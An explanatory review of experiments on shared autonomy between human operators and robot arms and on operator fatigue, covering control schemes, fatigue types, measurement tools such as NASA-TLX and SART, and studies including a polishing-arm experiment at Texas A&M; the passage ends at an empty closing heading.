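# Autonomy and fatigue in human-robot teams: what the experiments found

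## What are shared autonomy and operator fatigue, and how are they measured?

In shared autonomy, a person and a robot both decide what the robot does during a task. For example, a worker polishing a metal plate with a robot arm pushes a joystick to move the tool along the straight stretches. At each corner, the robot takes over, makes the turn and hands control back. It also limits how hard the tool presses on the metal throughout the job. The operator is the person who controls or supervises one or more robots. A robot's level of autonomy is the share of the task it does without the operator's input.

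Designers add autonomy partly to reduce operator fatigue. Steering by joystick for hours is tiring because it takes constant attention. Watching a robot that rarely needs help can also be tiring, because the operator must stay alert with little to do. Whether autonomy reduces fatigue therefore depends on the kind of fatigue and on how the operator and the robot divide the work.

### From teleoperation to supervisory control

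*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) sorts the possible arrangements into four groups. Teleoperation is at one end, with a person controlling each of the robot's movements from a distance. *From Canada to Japan* (2025) studies teleoperation over 10,000 km.

In blended control, which Crandall and colleagues call shared control, the robot continuously combines the operator's instructions with its own assessment of the surroundings. In the mildest version, safeguarding, the operator keeps most of the authority and the robot only prevents harmful movements. An early example of blended control was the German Aerospace Center's ROTEX experiment in space in the early 1990s, in which a robot arm used its own sensor readings to control fine movements such as turning a shaft.

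Under traded control, a person and a robot take turns being in control. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), operators stood and steered a pair of robot arms with two handles. They felt a cue through the handles when the robot's assistance switched on, and they regained control when the assistance ended.

Supervisory control is at the far end: the robot acts alone while a person sets goals, monitors it and steps in when needed. In *Accounting for Fatigue in Systems Design and Operations*, Matthews describes an experiment in which student volunteers oversaw several simulated drones this way for an hour.

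Real systems often mix blended and traded control. The polishing arm limits its pressure all the time, which is blended control, and takes over at the corners, which is traded control. Even a capable robot may still need its operator's help. The simulated telepresence robot in *Sharing but Not Caring* (2025) could navigate by itself but could not detect toxic pools or people standing along its path, so the driver had to contribute whether control was blended or traded.

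Researchers do not agree on what "shared autonomy" means. *Shared Control/Autonomy* (Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues, 2026) reports that engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory introduced the term "shared control" in the early 1970s, and that "shared autonomy" followed nearly twenty years later. Some researchers use "shared autonomy" only for systems that adjust their own level of autonomy, while Hagenow and colleagues treat the two terms as interchangeable. *A topology of shared control systems* also reports a lack of consensus, which makes it harder for surgeons, car makers and other users to learn from one another. In its broad sense, shared autonomy includes both blended and traded control. When the person, the robot or both can change the level of autonomy during a task, this is usually called adaptive autonomy.

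The more autonomous the robot, the longer the operator can look away. Crandall and colleagues describe this as a curve of robot performance against time without attention. The curve drops almost at once for a teleoperated robot, slopes downwards for intermediate arrangements, and stays flat for a fully autonomous robot, though at a level below what a skilled driver could reach (they were writing in 2005). More autonomy thus moves the operator from acting to watching, so researchers also measure reliance (how often the operator accepts what the automation does or recommends), takeover (the operator's resumption of control after the robot fails or hands over), and fan-out (the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once).

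### Kinds of fatigue

Mehta and Parasuraman (2013), in *Neuroergonomics*, define physical fatigue as the inability to maintain the required power after prolonged muscle use. It can affect one muscle group, as in assembly work, or the whole body, as in lifting and carrying. It can be detected from a loss of force or a change in a muscle's electrical signal.

Cognitive fatigue is a reduced capacity or willingness to sustain mental effort after demanding work or lost sleep. In *Approaches to inducing mental fatigue*, Goodman, Collins and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 experiments and acknowledged that a scientific definition "remains elusive". Most descriptions combine tiredness, low motivation and worse performance, but these need not occur together, because a tired person can keep up performance for a while by trying harder.

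Robotics researchers have mostly studied muscle fatigue. In *Human Factors Considerations and Metrics in Shared Space Human-Robot Collaboration*, Hopko, Wang and Mehta (2022) examined 61 experiments with robots that work beside people. Twelve measured fatigue, and eleven of those measured muscle fatigue or fatigue of unspecified origin. Only one used a tiredness questionnaire.

The most useful division of mental fatigue comes from research on driving. In *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue*, Chong and Baldwin (2021) separate three kinds by cause and suggest that the same mechanisms may operate in other monitoring jobs, such as radar operation and air traffic control.

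Active fatigue follows prolonged high demand. The traditional explanation is that concentration uses up some mental resource. Chong and Baldwin object that the brain's energy use hardly changes between rest and hard thinking. They propose instead that heavily used connections between brain cells grow stronger until the region needs to reset, and that parts of the brain then slip into brief local sleep while the person is still awake. This is still a hypothesis, and one of the experiments they cite for it, a driving-simulator study, also deprived its volunteers of sleep, so it cannot show how much of the effect long work alone would have on rested people. Whatever the mechanism, the obvious remedy is to lower the demand or to rest.

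Passive fatigue is the tiredness and disengagement that come from prolonged monitoring with little to do. Chong and Baldwin propose that the brain keeps weighing the drawbacks of staying on a task against its rewards, and that as monotonous monitoring goes on, the rewards shrink, arousal falls and attention drifts. They cite a simulator experiment by Körber and colleagues in which people monitored a car that steered itself. The participants' pupils gradually narrowed, a sign of falling arousal, and they reported more mind-wandering by the end. Reducing the workload further would not help such a driver, but adding rewards might. When Bier and colleagues turned manual driving into a game with rewards, drivers reported fatigue later and strayed from their lane less.

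Sleep-related fatigue depends on how long a person has been awake and on the time of day, regardless of the task. The remedy is sleep or a different shift. The body clock also affects how easily people tire from the other causes, monotony and overload.

A robot that takes over more of the work should reduce active fatigue, but it may cause passive fatigue and does not reduce fatigue from poor sleep. Experimenters who don't distinguish between these kinds of fatigue can find that autonomy helps or harms, depending on the task and the time of day.

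The vigilance decrement, a fall in the detection of rare events as time on watch grows, can come from any of the three. The psychologist N. H. Mackworth described it in 1948. Underload theorists think people's minds wander because the task is too dull, while overload theorists think people wear out because sustained attention is hard work. Chong and Baldwin think the underload theory may describe passive fatigue and the overload theory active fatigue. A missed alarm therefore isn't enough to tell why an operator's attention failed.

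### Fatigue, workload, boredom and sleepiness

Workload is the demand a task places on a person. Fatigue is a state that continues into the next task and sometimes into the next day. Heavy workload can cause fatigue, but a rested operator can work through five demanding minutes without becoming fatigued, and someone already exhausted may have a light workload. Boredom is a reaction to a dull task and may lift as soon as the task changes, but if it lasts long enough for the operator to disengage, it gradually becomes passive fatigue. Sleepiness is the pressure to fall asleep, which a person can feel even after a day without demanding work.

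Matthews offers evidence that these distinctions matter in practice. He treats fatigue as low task engagement, meaning tiredness, apathy and distractibility, and distress as a separate response to overload. In a simulation with 151 student volunteers who operated a ground robot remotely, workload ratings correlated at 0.61 with distress and −0.17 with engagement. Squaring these correlations shows that workload shared about 37% of its variation with distress but under 3% with engagement, so workload ratings in this experiment were a poor guide to who was fatigued.

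### What the instruments record, and what they miss

The simplest measure is a self-rating, such as a single question about fatigue answered on a scale from 1 to 7. It takes seconds and captures how people feel, which no sensor does directly. But people use the scale differently. Kalatzis, Hopko and colleagues (2022), in *Sex Parity in Cognitive Fatigue Model Development for Effective Human-Robot Collaboration*, trained fatigue detectors on such ratings and found that the detectors were less accurate for women, probably because women and men report fatigue differently. Self-ratings also don't always match performance. In *Autonomic nervous alterations associated with daily level of fatigue*, volunteers felt more tired after a fatiguing task but worked faster on the next test. Practice may explain the speed, and their errors tended to rise, though not significantly.

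NASA-TLX is a questionnaire that rates workload on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Hagenow and colleagues found it to be the most common evaluation tool in 195 papers on shared control and shared autonomy published between 2020 and 2024. Many of these studies were small, with a median of ten participants among those that had more than two. None of the NASA-TLX scales measures tiredness, boredom or sleep. A tired operator may well give a higher effort rating because the same job feels harder, but a researcher can't tell from the score alone whether the job was harder or the operator was more tired.

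The psychomotor vigilance test measures reaction time. A signal appears on a screen at unpredictable intervals, usually over ten minutes, and the person presses a button each time they see it. Slow or missed responses are a sensitive sign of lost sleep. The test has drawbacks for robot work. The operator has to leave the robot to take it, which may itself rouse a bored person, and quick reactions do not guarantee sound judgement about a robot's odd behaviour. The test is also tedious, and Goodman and colleagues list two experiments that used it to produce mental fatigue.

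A chest sensor can continuously record heart rate variability, the variation in the time between successive heartbeats, without interrupting the operator. One common index, RMSSD, is the square root of the average squared difference between neighbouring intervals. If three successive intervals last 800, 840 and 810 milliseconds, the differences are 40 and −30, their squares average 1,250, and RMSSD is about 35 milliseconds. Higher values generally indicate more activity in the vagus nerve, which slows the heart at rest.

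Heart rate variability is hard to interpret as a measure of fatigue. Matuz, van der Linden and colleagues (2021), in *Enhanced cardiac vagal tone in mental fatigue*, report stronger vagal activity as people tired over about an hour and a half of a memory task. *The Impact of Mental Fatigue on the Accuracy of Penalty Kicks* reports the opposite, a fall in RMSSD after the researchers induced mental fatigue in soccer players. One plausible explanation is that acute stress lowers the index while slow disengagement raises it, but then an experimenter has to know which is happening before interpreting the signal. Patterns may also differ between people, as the title of a recent study by Borovkova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), *Individual Patterns of Heart Rate Variability During Prolonged Cognitive Load*, suggests. In Matthews's ground-robot simulation, heart rate variability also correlated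 only weakly with workload as measured by NASA-TLX (0.11), and he concludes that no single measure is adequate.

Situation awareness means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what comes next. It is not a measure of fatigue, but it matters here because a tired or disengaged operator may lose track of the robot. One way to assess it is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART. After the task, operators rate how well they understood the situation, how much attention it demanded and how much attention they had to give, which is called supply. The score is

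situation awareness = understanding − (demand − supply).

An operator with 16 points for understanding, 7 for demand and 11 for supply has a SART score of 16 − (7 − 11) = 20. If the robot does more and the operator becomes less engaged, so that supply drops to 8, the score falls to 16 − (7 − 8) = 17. The score also falls to 17 if the operator stays fully engaged but a more complicated scene raises demand to 10, since 16 − (10 − 11) = 17. A published SART total is therefore of limited use without its three parts, because it doesn't show whether the operator needs more to do or less.

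A more basic weakness of SART is that people cannot rate what they failed to notice. Some researchers therefore freeze a simulation and ask the operator what is going on, although this interrupts the work. Because SART's formula subtracts demand, it also builds in a link between awareness and workload that researchers may want to test. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024) studied such a link in people operating unmanned vehicles on an inspection task and found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose. They did not set out to measure fatigue.

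### Two ways to study a tired operator

An experimenter can tire people before they touch the robot, usually with a demanding computer task. In 38 of the 72 experiments that Goodman and colleagues reviewed, this was a version of the Stroop task, in which a person names the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The polishing-arm researchers used an hour-long memory test. For comparison, other volunteers watch a film or do something easier, or the same volunteers come back rested on another day. Since the experimenter controls both fatigue and the robot's level of autonomy, this design can show whether assistance helps someone who is already tired. But the fatigue comes from another activity and may begin to wear off when the robot task starts. An hour of hard mental work also produces mainly active fatigue, so this method reveals little about an operator dulled by a quiet night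 of monitoring.

The experimenter can instead let fatigue build up during the task and compare early with late performance. This is the way to find out whether a given level of autonomy is tiring. But people also get better with practice, which can hide a decline, and they get bored. Matuz and colleagues partly addressed this by having a second group watch documentaries, and by adding a 12-minute break and another block of work to see what recovered after rest. In robot studies, practice also carries over from one level of autonomy to the next. To avoid this, *Affective Shared Autonomy* gave each participant only one condition, which left ten people in each of three groups.

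Both designs take hours, longer than a typical product trial. Suppose a company compares a joystick-driven robot with one that needs only supervision. Each operator works for ten minutes and fills in a NASA-TLX form, and supervision halves the workload score. The result may be correct for those ten minutes, but they are about 2% of an eight-hour shift. It doesn't show how the supervisor will be doing in the sixth hour, when the low demand that produced the good score may have become the problem. Physical signs can also be slow to appear. In *Cross-Modal Conflict Increases With Time-on-Task in a Temporal Discrimination Task*, heart rate did not start to fall significantly until the fourth of five blocks of work.

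Short tasks can cause some fatigue. Goodman and colleagues cite an analysis in which mental effort impaired later physical performance whether the effort lasted more or less than half an hour. But experimenters chose those tasks because they were draining, and robot demonstrations are usually undemanding.

*From Canada to Japan* illustrates the limits of using a workload questionnaire to study fatigue. Its participants reported low workload overall, but they rated mental demand about 15% higher in the second session (p = 0.037). The researchers took this as a possible sign that longer use would tire people and that they might need breaks. However, they compared six scales by session, robot and order, and with eighteen comparisons, about one result would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance. Even if the increase was real, it was an increase in workload, not fatigue. To learn how a full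 shift affects operators, they would have had to keep people at the controls for hours, ask them how tired they were, and check how many faults they still caught near the end.

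## Does sharing control with a robot make the work less tiring?

Robot assistance usually reduces how much an operator has to steer, and most people in recent experiments rated assisted work as less demanding than teleoperation. The researchers measured effort or workload, not fatigue, so these experiments don't show that assistance leaves people less tired. The difference matters because some kinds of assistance reduce hand movements but give the operator something new to watch and correct.

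### How the robot combines its movement with the operator's

A person might use a joystick to steer a fork held by a robot arm towards one of three bites of food on a plate. To help, the robot estimates which bite the person wants, computes its own movement towards that bite and combines this movement with the joystick command. It repeats the calculation many times a second as the fork moves.

Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, estimate the goal from the joystick commands. They assume that people steer fairly efficiently towards what they want, so a command that would be a detour on the way to the left bite makes the left bite less likely. Bayes' rule turns this assumption into a probability for each goal:

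p(goal | commands) = p(commands | goal) × p(goal) ÷ p(commands).

Suppose the three bites are equally likely at first. A push to the left has a probability of 0.6 if the person wants the left bite, 0.3 if they want the middle one and 0.1 if they want the right one. After one push, the probability that they want the left bite is 0.6. After a second identical push, it is 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01), or about 0.78. The calculation excludes the movements the robot adds, because counting them as evidence would keep raising the probability of the robot's first guess.

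The simplest way to combine the two movements is linear blending:

action = (1 − α) × human + α × robot.

Here α is the robot's share of control, from 0 for teleoperation to 1 for full autonomy. Suppose the person's command is 4 cm per second to the right, and the robot's is 2 cm per second to the right and 2 forward. With α at 0.5, the fork moves right at 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 cm per second and forward at 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 cm per second. With α at 0.25, it moves right at 3.5 cm per second and forward at 0.5, which is closer to the person's command.

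Many systems raise α as the robot's confidence about the goal increases, and give no help until that confidence reaches a threshold. That can take a long time when the possible goals are close together. When Javdani and colleagues tested such a blending system on the feeding task, it took 29.4 seconds on average to reach the threshold, and it helped for only 31% of the time. Blending can also turn two good movements into a bad one. If the person steers left around a glass and the robot steers right, the average goes straight into the glass.

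### Helping before the goal is clear

A robot can often do something useful without knowing exactly what the person wants. Whichever bite the person prefers, the fork has to point downwards and get closer to the plate. Javdani and colleagues therefore designed a system that picks the movement with the lowest expected cost across all the possible goals:

expected cost = sum over goals of p(goal) × remaining cost if that is the goal.

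Suppose there are two bites, left and right, each equally likely to be the target. Turning the fork downwards saves five seconds whichever one it is. Moving towards the left bite saves six seconds if the guess is right and wastes six if it is wrong, so its expected saving is zero. The system therefore turns the fork, while a blending system would still be waiting.

An exact solution would take too much computation, because the robot's estimate of the goal keeps changing as the person steers. The researchers use an approximation called hindsight optimisation, which assumes that the robot will learn the true goal at the next moment. As a result, the robot never moves just to find out what the person wants. That is acceptable with a joystick, since the person keeps supplying information anyway. The system also adds its movement to the person's instead of averaging the two, so the joystick command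 keeps its full strength.

The researchers first compared this planning system with blending in a simple grasping task. Ten people who had worked with robots before, though not with this one, picked up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster with planning and moved the joystick less, but they felt more in control with blending. They also tended to prefer blending, though not to a statistically significant degree. One participant disliked the feeling that the planning system had "a mind of its own".

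The recordings suggest a reason for the split. Some people who liked planning let the robot do most of the work and only nudged it towards the right object. Those who liked blending often pushed against the planning system's movements, so part of their effort went into counteracting its help.

The feeding experiment was harder and included two more conditions, teleoperation and full autonomy. The analysis covered 22 able-bodied adults, who each made five attempts with each of the four methods. The joystick controlled only two directions of movement at a time, so participants, like users of commercial assistive arms, had to press a button to switch between sets of movements, called modes. Joystick input fell with each step from teleoperation to blending, planning and full autonomy. With planning, eight of the 22 participants never switched modes, and more attempts succeeded than with teleoperation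 or blending.

Full autonomy was the fastest method and needed no steering, but on average people ranked it below teleoperation. The difference was again not significant. Many objected that the robot chose the bite for them, and one said it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". The experiment therefore can't separate dislike of automatic movement from dislike of losing the choice. People might have been happier with a robot that let them choose a bite and then did everything else.

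Planning also caused trouble when the camera got a bite's position slightly wrong, because the robot kept moving the fork back to the wrong spot while the person tried to correct it. Joystick counts record this only as extra movement, and Javdani and colleagues didn't ask participants how mentally demanding or tiring the struggle was.

### Blending with a pretrained robot policy

Some newer systems do without an explicit estimate of the goal. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, blended people's commands with those of a pretrained policy, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Whenever the person let go of the controls, the policy took over completely, with α at 1. When the person steered, one of three rules set α. Under takeover, α dropped to 0 and the person had full control. Under equal blending, it was always 0.5. The remaining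 rule set α by how far the two commands agreed:

α = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−6c)),

where c is the cosine of the angle between the commands. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. In the earlier fork example, the commands are 45 degrees apart, so c is 0.71 and α is about 0.99. The arm follows the robot's command almost exactly. If the person pushes directly against the robot, α falls to about 0.002 and the person is effectively in sole control.

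Fourteen able-bodied people tried the rules with a gamepad. In simulation, they put cups on plates and objects in drawers. Thirteen of them also used a real arm, which they watched through a webcam, to stack cups and take a pen out of a cup. The participants didn't know which rule was active. The researchers had picked tasks that the policy handled badly, and on its own it succeeded in 8.3% of attempts. The table gives Zhou and colleagues' results for the participants. Times are for successful attempts only, and NASA-TLX scores run from 0 to 100.

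| | Teleoperation | Takeover | Equal blending | Agreement rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real arm: success | 34.5% | 77.4% | 64.3% | 67.2% |
| Real arm: time | 42.4 s | 37.8 s | 34.4 s | 36.1 s |
| Real arm: share of time the person steered | 100% | 44.3% | 45.4% | 43.0% |
| Real arm: NASA-TLX | 53.8 | 36.2 | 38.5 | 41.2 |
| Simulation: success | 44.0% | 65.5% | 44.0% | 75.0% |
| Simulation: time | 23.2 s | 21.4 s | 17.8 s | 20.3 s |
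| Simulation: NASA-TLX | 49.0 | 32.2 | 53.1 | 31.1 |

Every form of assistance reduced workload on the real arm, but equal blending didn't reduce it in simulation. The researchers think this is probably because one task required people to steer against the policy for a long stretch. Equal blending fixes α at 0.5, so equal and opposite commands cancel out and the arm stands still. The paper's headline figure for simulation, a 20.8% reduction in workload, is an average over all three rules, so it doesn't show that equal blending failed to help.

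Some of the improvement may also come from succeeding more often. NASA-TLX covers performance and frustration as well as effort, and teleoperators failed in about two thirds of their attempts with the real arm. People who fail less often will probably give lower workload scores even if the steering is no easier.

The researchers also tested the system at home with a 40-year-old man with quadriplegia, who was very experienced with robot arms and used shoulder movements to work large joysticks. On the real arm, assistance cut his task times by 15.5% without changing his success rate. Yet he preferred teleoperation overall and rated it as the least work, at 27.5, against 36.7 for takeover, 40.0 for the agreement rule and 44.2 for equal blending. Zhou and colleagues suggest that his skill explains this. Teleoperation already took him little effort, and he had no training with the assistance and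 wasn't told which rule was active, so he may have had to work out what the robot was doing. One man's ratings can't settle whether assistance makes the work less tiring, but they show that it can feel like more work even when it saves time.

### Small corrections and muscle signals

Another approach leaves the large movements to the operator and trains the robot to make small corrections. In *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded less than five minutes of teleoperation for each task and used the recordings to build a simple model of a human operator. In simulation, this model steered while a correction program learned by trial and error which adjustments led to success. The researchers then used the program on a real arm to adjust each of a person's commands.

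Sixteen male students in their twenties tested it by moving a small replica of the arm by hand. The twelve beginners either meshed gears or inserted a peg, and the four experienced operators threaded a nut onto a bolt. These jobs allow less than a millimetre of clearance, which is difficult to judge by remote control. Participants alternated between assisted and unassisted attempts, making ten of each for the gears, eight for the peg and five for the nut.

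Assistance raised success rates, by up to 30% for the nut, and generally made the work faster. Participants also gave lower workload ratings on several seven-point scales. Unlike the gamepad users, they knew when they had help, and their instructions described what the robot would do. Their expectations could have influenced the ratings, but are less likely to explain why they inserted more pegs.

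Even giving a command can be hard work for someone who is paralysed. In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia*, Yang, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) made fabric sleeves with 128 electrodes for each forearm. The electrodes pick up faint muscle signals when a person tries to make a gesture, even if the hand doesn't visibly move. Two men with quadriplegia tested the gesture recognition, and one of them, aged 39, then used it to control a wheeled robot in his home over twelve days.

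The robot could help the user line up its arm with an object, navigate between rooms and slow down near obstacles. During navigation it moved forward only while he kept signalling, so he still had to hold the gesture or keep making corrections, though he no longer had to plan the route. Fetching an energy drink from the kitchen took 738 seconds in the one attempt without assistance and an average of 517 seconds in two attempts with it. His times for drinking from a cup varied 2.3 times as much without assistance as with automatic alignment.

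The workload results were less clear. His ratings fell over the days, and by the last day they were about the same with and without assistance. He had already practised for more than a week when the researchers switched on automatic alignment on day nine and room navigation on day eleven, so it is hard to separate the benefit of assistance from that of practice. The robot also made mistakes when assisting. In one attempt it mistook the cup for its lid, which was part of the reason the task took 75 seconds longer than without help.

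### From lower effort to less fatigue

None of these researchers measured fatigue. Javdani and colleagues counted joystick movements and mode switches, and the three teams from 2026 asked about workload. Unlike the polishing-arm researchers, none of them tired people beforehand. Yang and colleagues came closest to observing fatigue when they noted that on the fourth day their participant hadn't slept the night before and seemed to miss several cues while they were recording his gestures. But this was a lack of sleep, and he was training the gesture recogniser at the time, so the remark doesn't show whether assistance would have helped him.

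Most of the sessions were also too short to test for fatigue. In the gamepad study, an attempt ended after at most 30 seconds in simulation or 50 seconds on the real arm. Each person made six attempts with each method on the real arm, so each of those workload ratings covers at most five minutes of control. Each person's scored attempts with all four methods, in simulation and on the real arm, totaled at most 32 minutes.

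The assembly study came closer to a realistic working session. Sha and colleagues report more than 20 hours of trials, or about 75 minutes per participant on average. That may be long enough for people to get tired, but the participants kept alternating between methods, which helps keep practice from favouring one of them, and filled in the questionnaires only at the end. Any tiredness therefore built up under both methods, and the results can't show which one caused it.

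The home study was even longer, with daily use spread over more than four hours, including breaks and the time researchers spent retraining the gesture recogniser about twice a day. It had one participant, a man, and did not use a fatigue scale.

Mental demand rose 15% between the two sessions of *From Canada to Japan*, but this doesn't show whether sharing control makes the work less tiring either, because none of the 24 participants had robot assistance. They moved a bottle 40 cm with one robot and then with another, for about three minutes each, in a half-hour appointment. The second robot was always unfamiliar, so the rise could have come from learning how it behaved rather than from fatigue.

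Over a longer period, assistance may well delay active fatigue. The case is strongest for beginners doing precise work through an awkward interface, because they struggle most without help. It is weaker for experts, such as the man who preferred teleoperation, and weaker still when the robot's movements conflict with the operator's.

Lower effort could also fail to reduce fatigue in longer sessions, which short trials can't show. With the pretrained policy, people steered the real arm less than half of the time, but they had to watch for mistakes during the rest. That is a welcome break for the hands over five minutes, but after several hours the monitoring might cause passive fatigue, particularly if the robot rarely goes wrong.

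Fatigue also depends on the amount of work. On the real arm, a success took about 2.9 attempts on average with teleoperation and 1.3 with takeover. With assistance, an operator who has to complete a fixed number of tasks would finish much sooner, but one who works fixed hours would complete more tasks and could end the day just as tired.

Assistance could also reduce the number of demonstrations that operators have to record when they produce training data for robots. Sha and colleagues trained robot policies on demonstrations that participants had recorded with and without assistance. With equal numbers of successful demonstrations, the policy trained on assisted ones inserted the gear in 9 of 20 tests, and the one trained on unassisted ones never did. Recording fewer demonstrations might spare operators more effort than making each one easier, if their employer sets a target for demonstrations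 rather than hours.

A trial to test the effect on fatigue would have each operator work for several hours by teleoperation and for the same time with assistance, on different days and after a similar night's sleep. Operators would rate their tiredness at the start, at intervals and at the end. If tiredness on a seven-point scale rose from 2 to 5 during teleoperation and from 2 to 4 with assistance, assistance would have reduced the increase by one point. If it rose from 2 to 5 in both cases but workload ratings were lower with assistance, the robot would have made the work easier but not less tiring.

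The experimenters would also need to compare performance early and late in the work. They could make the robot head for the wrong object once in the first half hour and once in the last, and measure how long the operator takes to correct it. An operator who has steered little all day and reports low workload, but reacts much more slowly at the end, may have avoided active fatigue but developed passive fatigue. Running some sessions with a fixed number of tasks and others with a fixed number of hours would show whether any benefit comes from easier work or from less of it.

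## Does robot assistance help an operator who is already tired?

Robot assistance can help a tired operator, at least when the robot takes over a difficult part of the job. In the polishing-arm experiment at Texas A&M University, more assistance made people faster and more accurate, and the gains in speed did not differ significantly between rested people and people who had just spent an hour on a draining memory test. However, the experiment doesn't show that assistance made up for fatigue.

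Suppose that without assistance, a rested operator polishes 100 plates and a tired one polishes 90. If a robot adds 10 plates for each of them, they reach 110 and 100, so fatigue still reduces output by 10 plates. If the robot adds 10 plates for the rested operator and 20 for the tired one, both reach 110 and fatigue no longer reduces output. Statisticians call the second pattern an interaction, because the effect of assistance depends on whether the operator is tired. A factory gets more plates either way, but it needs the interaction if it relies on the robot to make the last hour of a shift as good as the first.

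The review chapter *Fatigue Automation and Autonomy* describes how automation affects operators' fatigue and how tired operators may, in turn, make poorer use of automation. They can misjudge both how much effort to put in and how far to trust the system.

### Polishing metal after an hour of memory tests

Sarah Hopko and three colleagues recruited 16 engineering students, eight women and eight men, with an average age of 25. Each student visited the laboratory twice. One visit began with the hour-long memory test, the other had no memory test, and the researchers balanced the order of the visits across the group. In the test, a white circle jumped to a new position on a three-by-three grid every two seconds, about 1,800 times in all. The student had to press the space bar whenever the circle landed where it had been two jumps earlier.

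The students then polished metal plates by steering a UR10, an industrial robot arm, with a joystick. The path was a squared-off S with three straight stretches and two U-turns. With low assistance, the student steered the whole way and the robot only kept the downward force below 15 newtons. With high assistance, the robot also took over the steering at the U-turns, and a blue box on the screen showed when it was in control. On each visit, the students did ten trials at each level of assistance, each lasting 60 to 70 seconds.

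The students rated their fatigue from 1 to 7 after every trial. After every ten trials, they also filled in two questionnaires, NASA-TLX for workload and SART for situation awareness.

The table shows averages. Each pair of columns combines results across the other factor, so the "rested" figures include both levels of assistance. A dash means the researchers reported no difference for that pair.

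| | Rested | After memory test | Low assistance | High assistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (cm per second) | 1.435 | 1.421 | 1.388 | 1.468 |
| Deviation from the path (cm) | – | – | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Rated fatigue (1 to 7) | 2.07 | 4.33 | 3.41 | 2.98 |
| Attentional supply (SART) | – | – | 11.25 | 10.13 |
| Attentional demand (SART) | 6.22 | 8.28 | – | – |
| Situation awareness (SART total) | 20.50 | 17.42 | 19.63 | 18.29 |

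The memory test clearly tired people, since their fatigue ratings more than doubled, but it slowed them by only 1% (p = 0.031). High assistance made them almost 6% faster (p < 0.001) and halved their average distance from the path. The joystick had no throttle, and the arm either moved at a set speed or braked to a stop, so a slower trial meant more stopping and starting.

In this experiment, a tired operator with high assistance would have done slightly better than a rested operator with low assistance, averaging about 1.46 cm per second compared with about 1.40. This estimate assumes that the effects of fatigue and assistance simply add together.

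### Assistance did not clearly make up for fatigue

The researchers found no significant interaction between fatigue and assistance in the speed data, though with 16 people they could have missed a small one. There was also little for assistance to make up for, because fatigue slowed people by only 0.014 cm per second on average across both levels of assistance. If high assistance had removed this effect entirely, tired people would have been 0.028 cm per second slower than rested ones in the low-assistance trials and no slower in the high-assistance trials. That difference of 0.028 cm per second is about a third of the speed that assistance added for everyone.

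Tired people stayed as close to the path as rested ones, so there was no loss of accuracy for the robot's help to offset either. The memory test may have caused a kind of strain that doesn't affect polishing, or the polishing may have been too easy. The researchers suspected that the test was so much more demanding than the polishing that people began to recover once they picked up the joystick.

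High assistance improved results partly because the robot steered the turns, the hardest part of the path, without pausing before them. But people also kept closer to the line on the straight stretches, which they still steered themselves. The robot may have left the tool better aligned after each turn, or the turns may have given people a few seconds' rest. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and only the second involves fatigue.

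The closest result to a significant interaction between fatigue and assistance came from a questionnaire. Tired people rated the task as more demanding of their attention, and this increase seemed to be larger with low assistance (p = 0.064). One would expect this if assistance protected tired people in particular, but the result fell just short of the usual threshold for significance, as did several others.

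The researchers called any result with a p-value between 0.05 and 0.1 "marginally significant". They tested fatigue, assistance, the operator's sex and every combination of the three, which makes seven tests for each measure. There were 12 measures (one fatigue question, six NASA-TLX scales, three SART scales and the two totals), so they ran 84 tests. About four results would be marginally significant by chance, and ten were. Some of the ten probably reflect real effects, but nobody can tell which without repeating the experiment.

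### Rest, or less engagement?

With high assistance, people rated themselves 0.43 points less tired on the seven-point scale (p = 0.032), about a fifth of the 2.26 points that the memory test had added. This is direct evidence that a robot's help can lower an operator's reported fatigue. Total workload on NASA-TLX didn't change significantly with assistance, although people reported less effort (5.8 against 7.2).

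It is harder to say how the difference arose. People might have recovered with high assistance, so that their fatigue fell from trial to trial. Their fatigue might instead have risen more slowly than with low assistance, or they might have given lower ratings from the first trial because the job was more pleasant. The researchers could have looked for these patterns in the ratings from each trial, but they averaged the ten ratings in each block before analysing them.

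The researchers based their case for recovery partly on heart rate variability, using recordings from the 13 people whose data were usable. They compared an index of vagus nerve activity over five minutes at the start of each block and five minutes from the sixth trial onwards. Late in the block, this activity seemed higher after the memory test than on the rested day, but only with high assistance. The combined effect was marginal (p = 0.067). The researchers took the higher activity as a sign of recovery because others had found that mental fatigue lowers it.

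However, Matuz and colleagues found that vagal activity rises as people tire. If they are right, the same recordings would suggest that people were becoming less engaged. Texas A&M Today's *Combating Fatigue With Autonomy*, the university's account of the experiment, left out this uncertainty and reported that "increased assistance allows for cognitive fatigue recovery".

Attentional supply, the part of the situation-awareness ratings that covers alertness and engagement, fell by 1.1 points with high assistance (p = 0.011). Operators who pay less attention while the robot handles a turn may be resting sensibly, but they may also be slow to notice when it handles one badly. No such fault occurred in the experiment, so the ratings can't show whether the lost attention mattered.

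The fall in the SART total with assistance was only marginally significant (p = 0.089), as was the larger fall after the memory test (p = 0.090). Fatigue made people feel that the task demanded more of their attention, while assistance led them to give it less attention. If both effects are real, a tired operator with a very helpful robot could lose awareness in two ways at once. Making the robot do even more would reduce the demand but might also lower the operator's attention further.

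Women and men both did better with assistance, but women's ratings of their own performance rose from 14.5 to 16.1, while men's stayed at about 14. Operators who don't notice a benefit have little reason to switch assistance on when they have the choice. Hopko told the university that she worried both about tired operators relying too heavily on the robot and about operators leaving useful help unused. This experiment didn't let people choose whether to have assistance, so it couldn't show how often they would have asked for help when tired.

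### How many more plates in a day?

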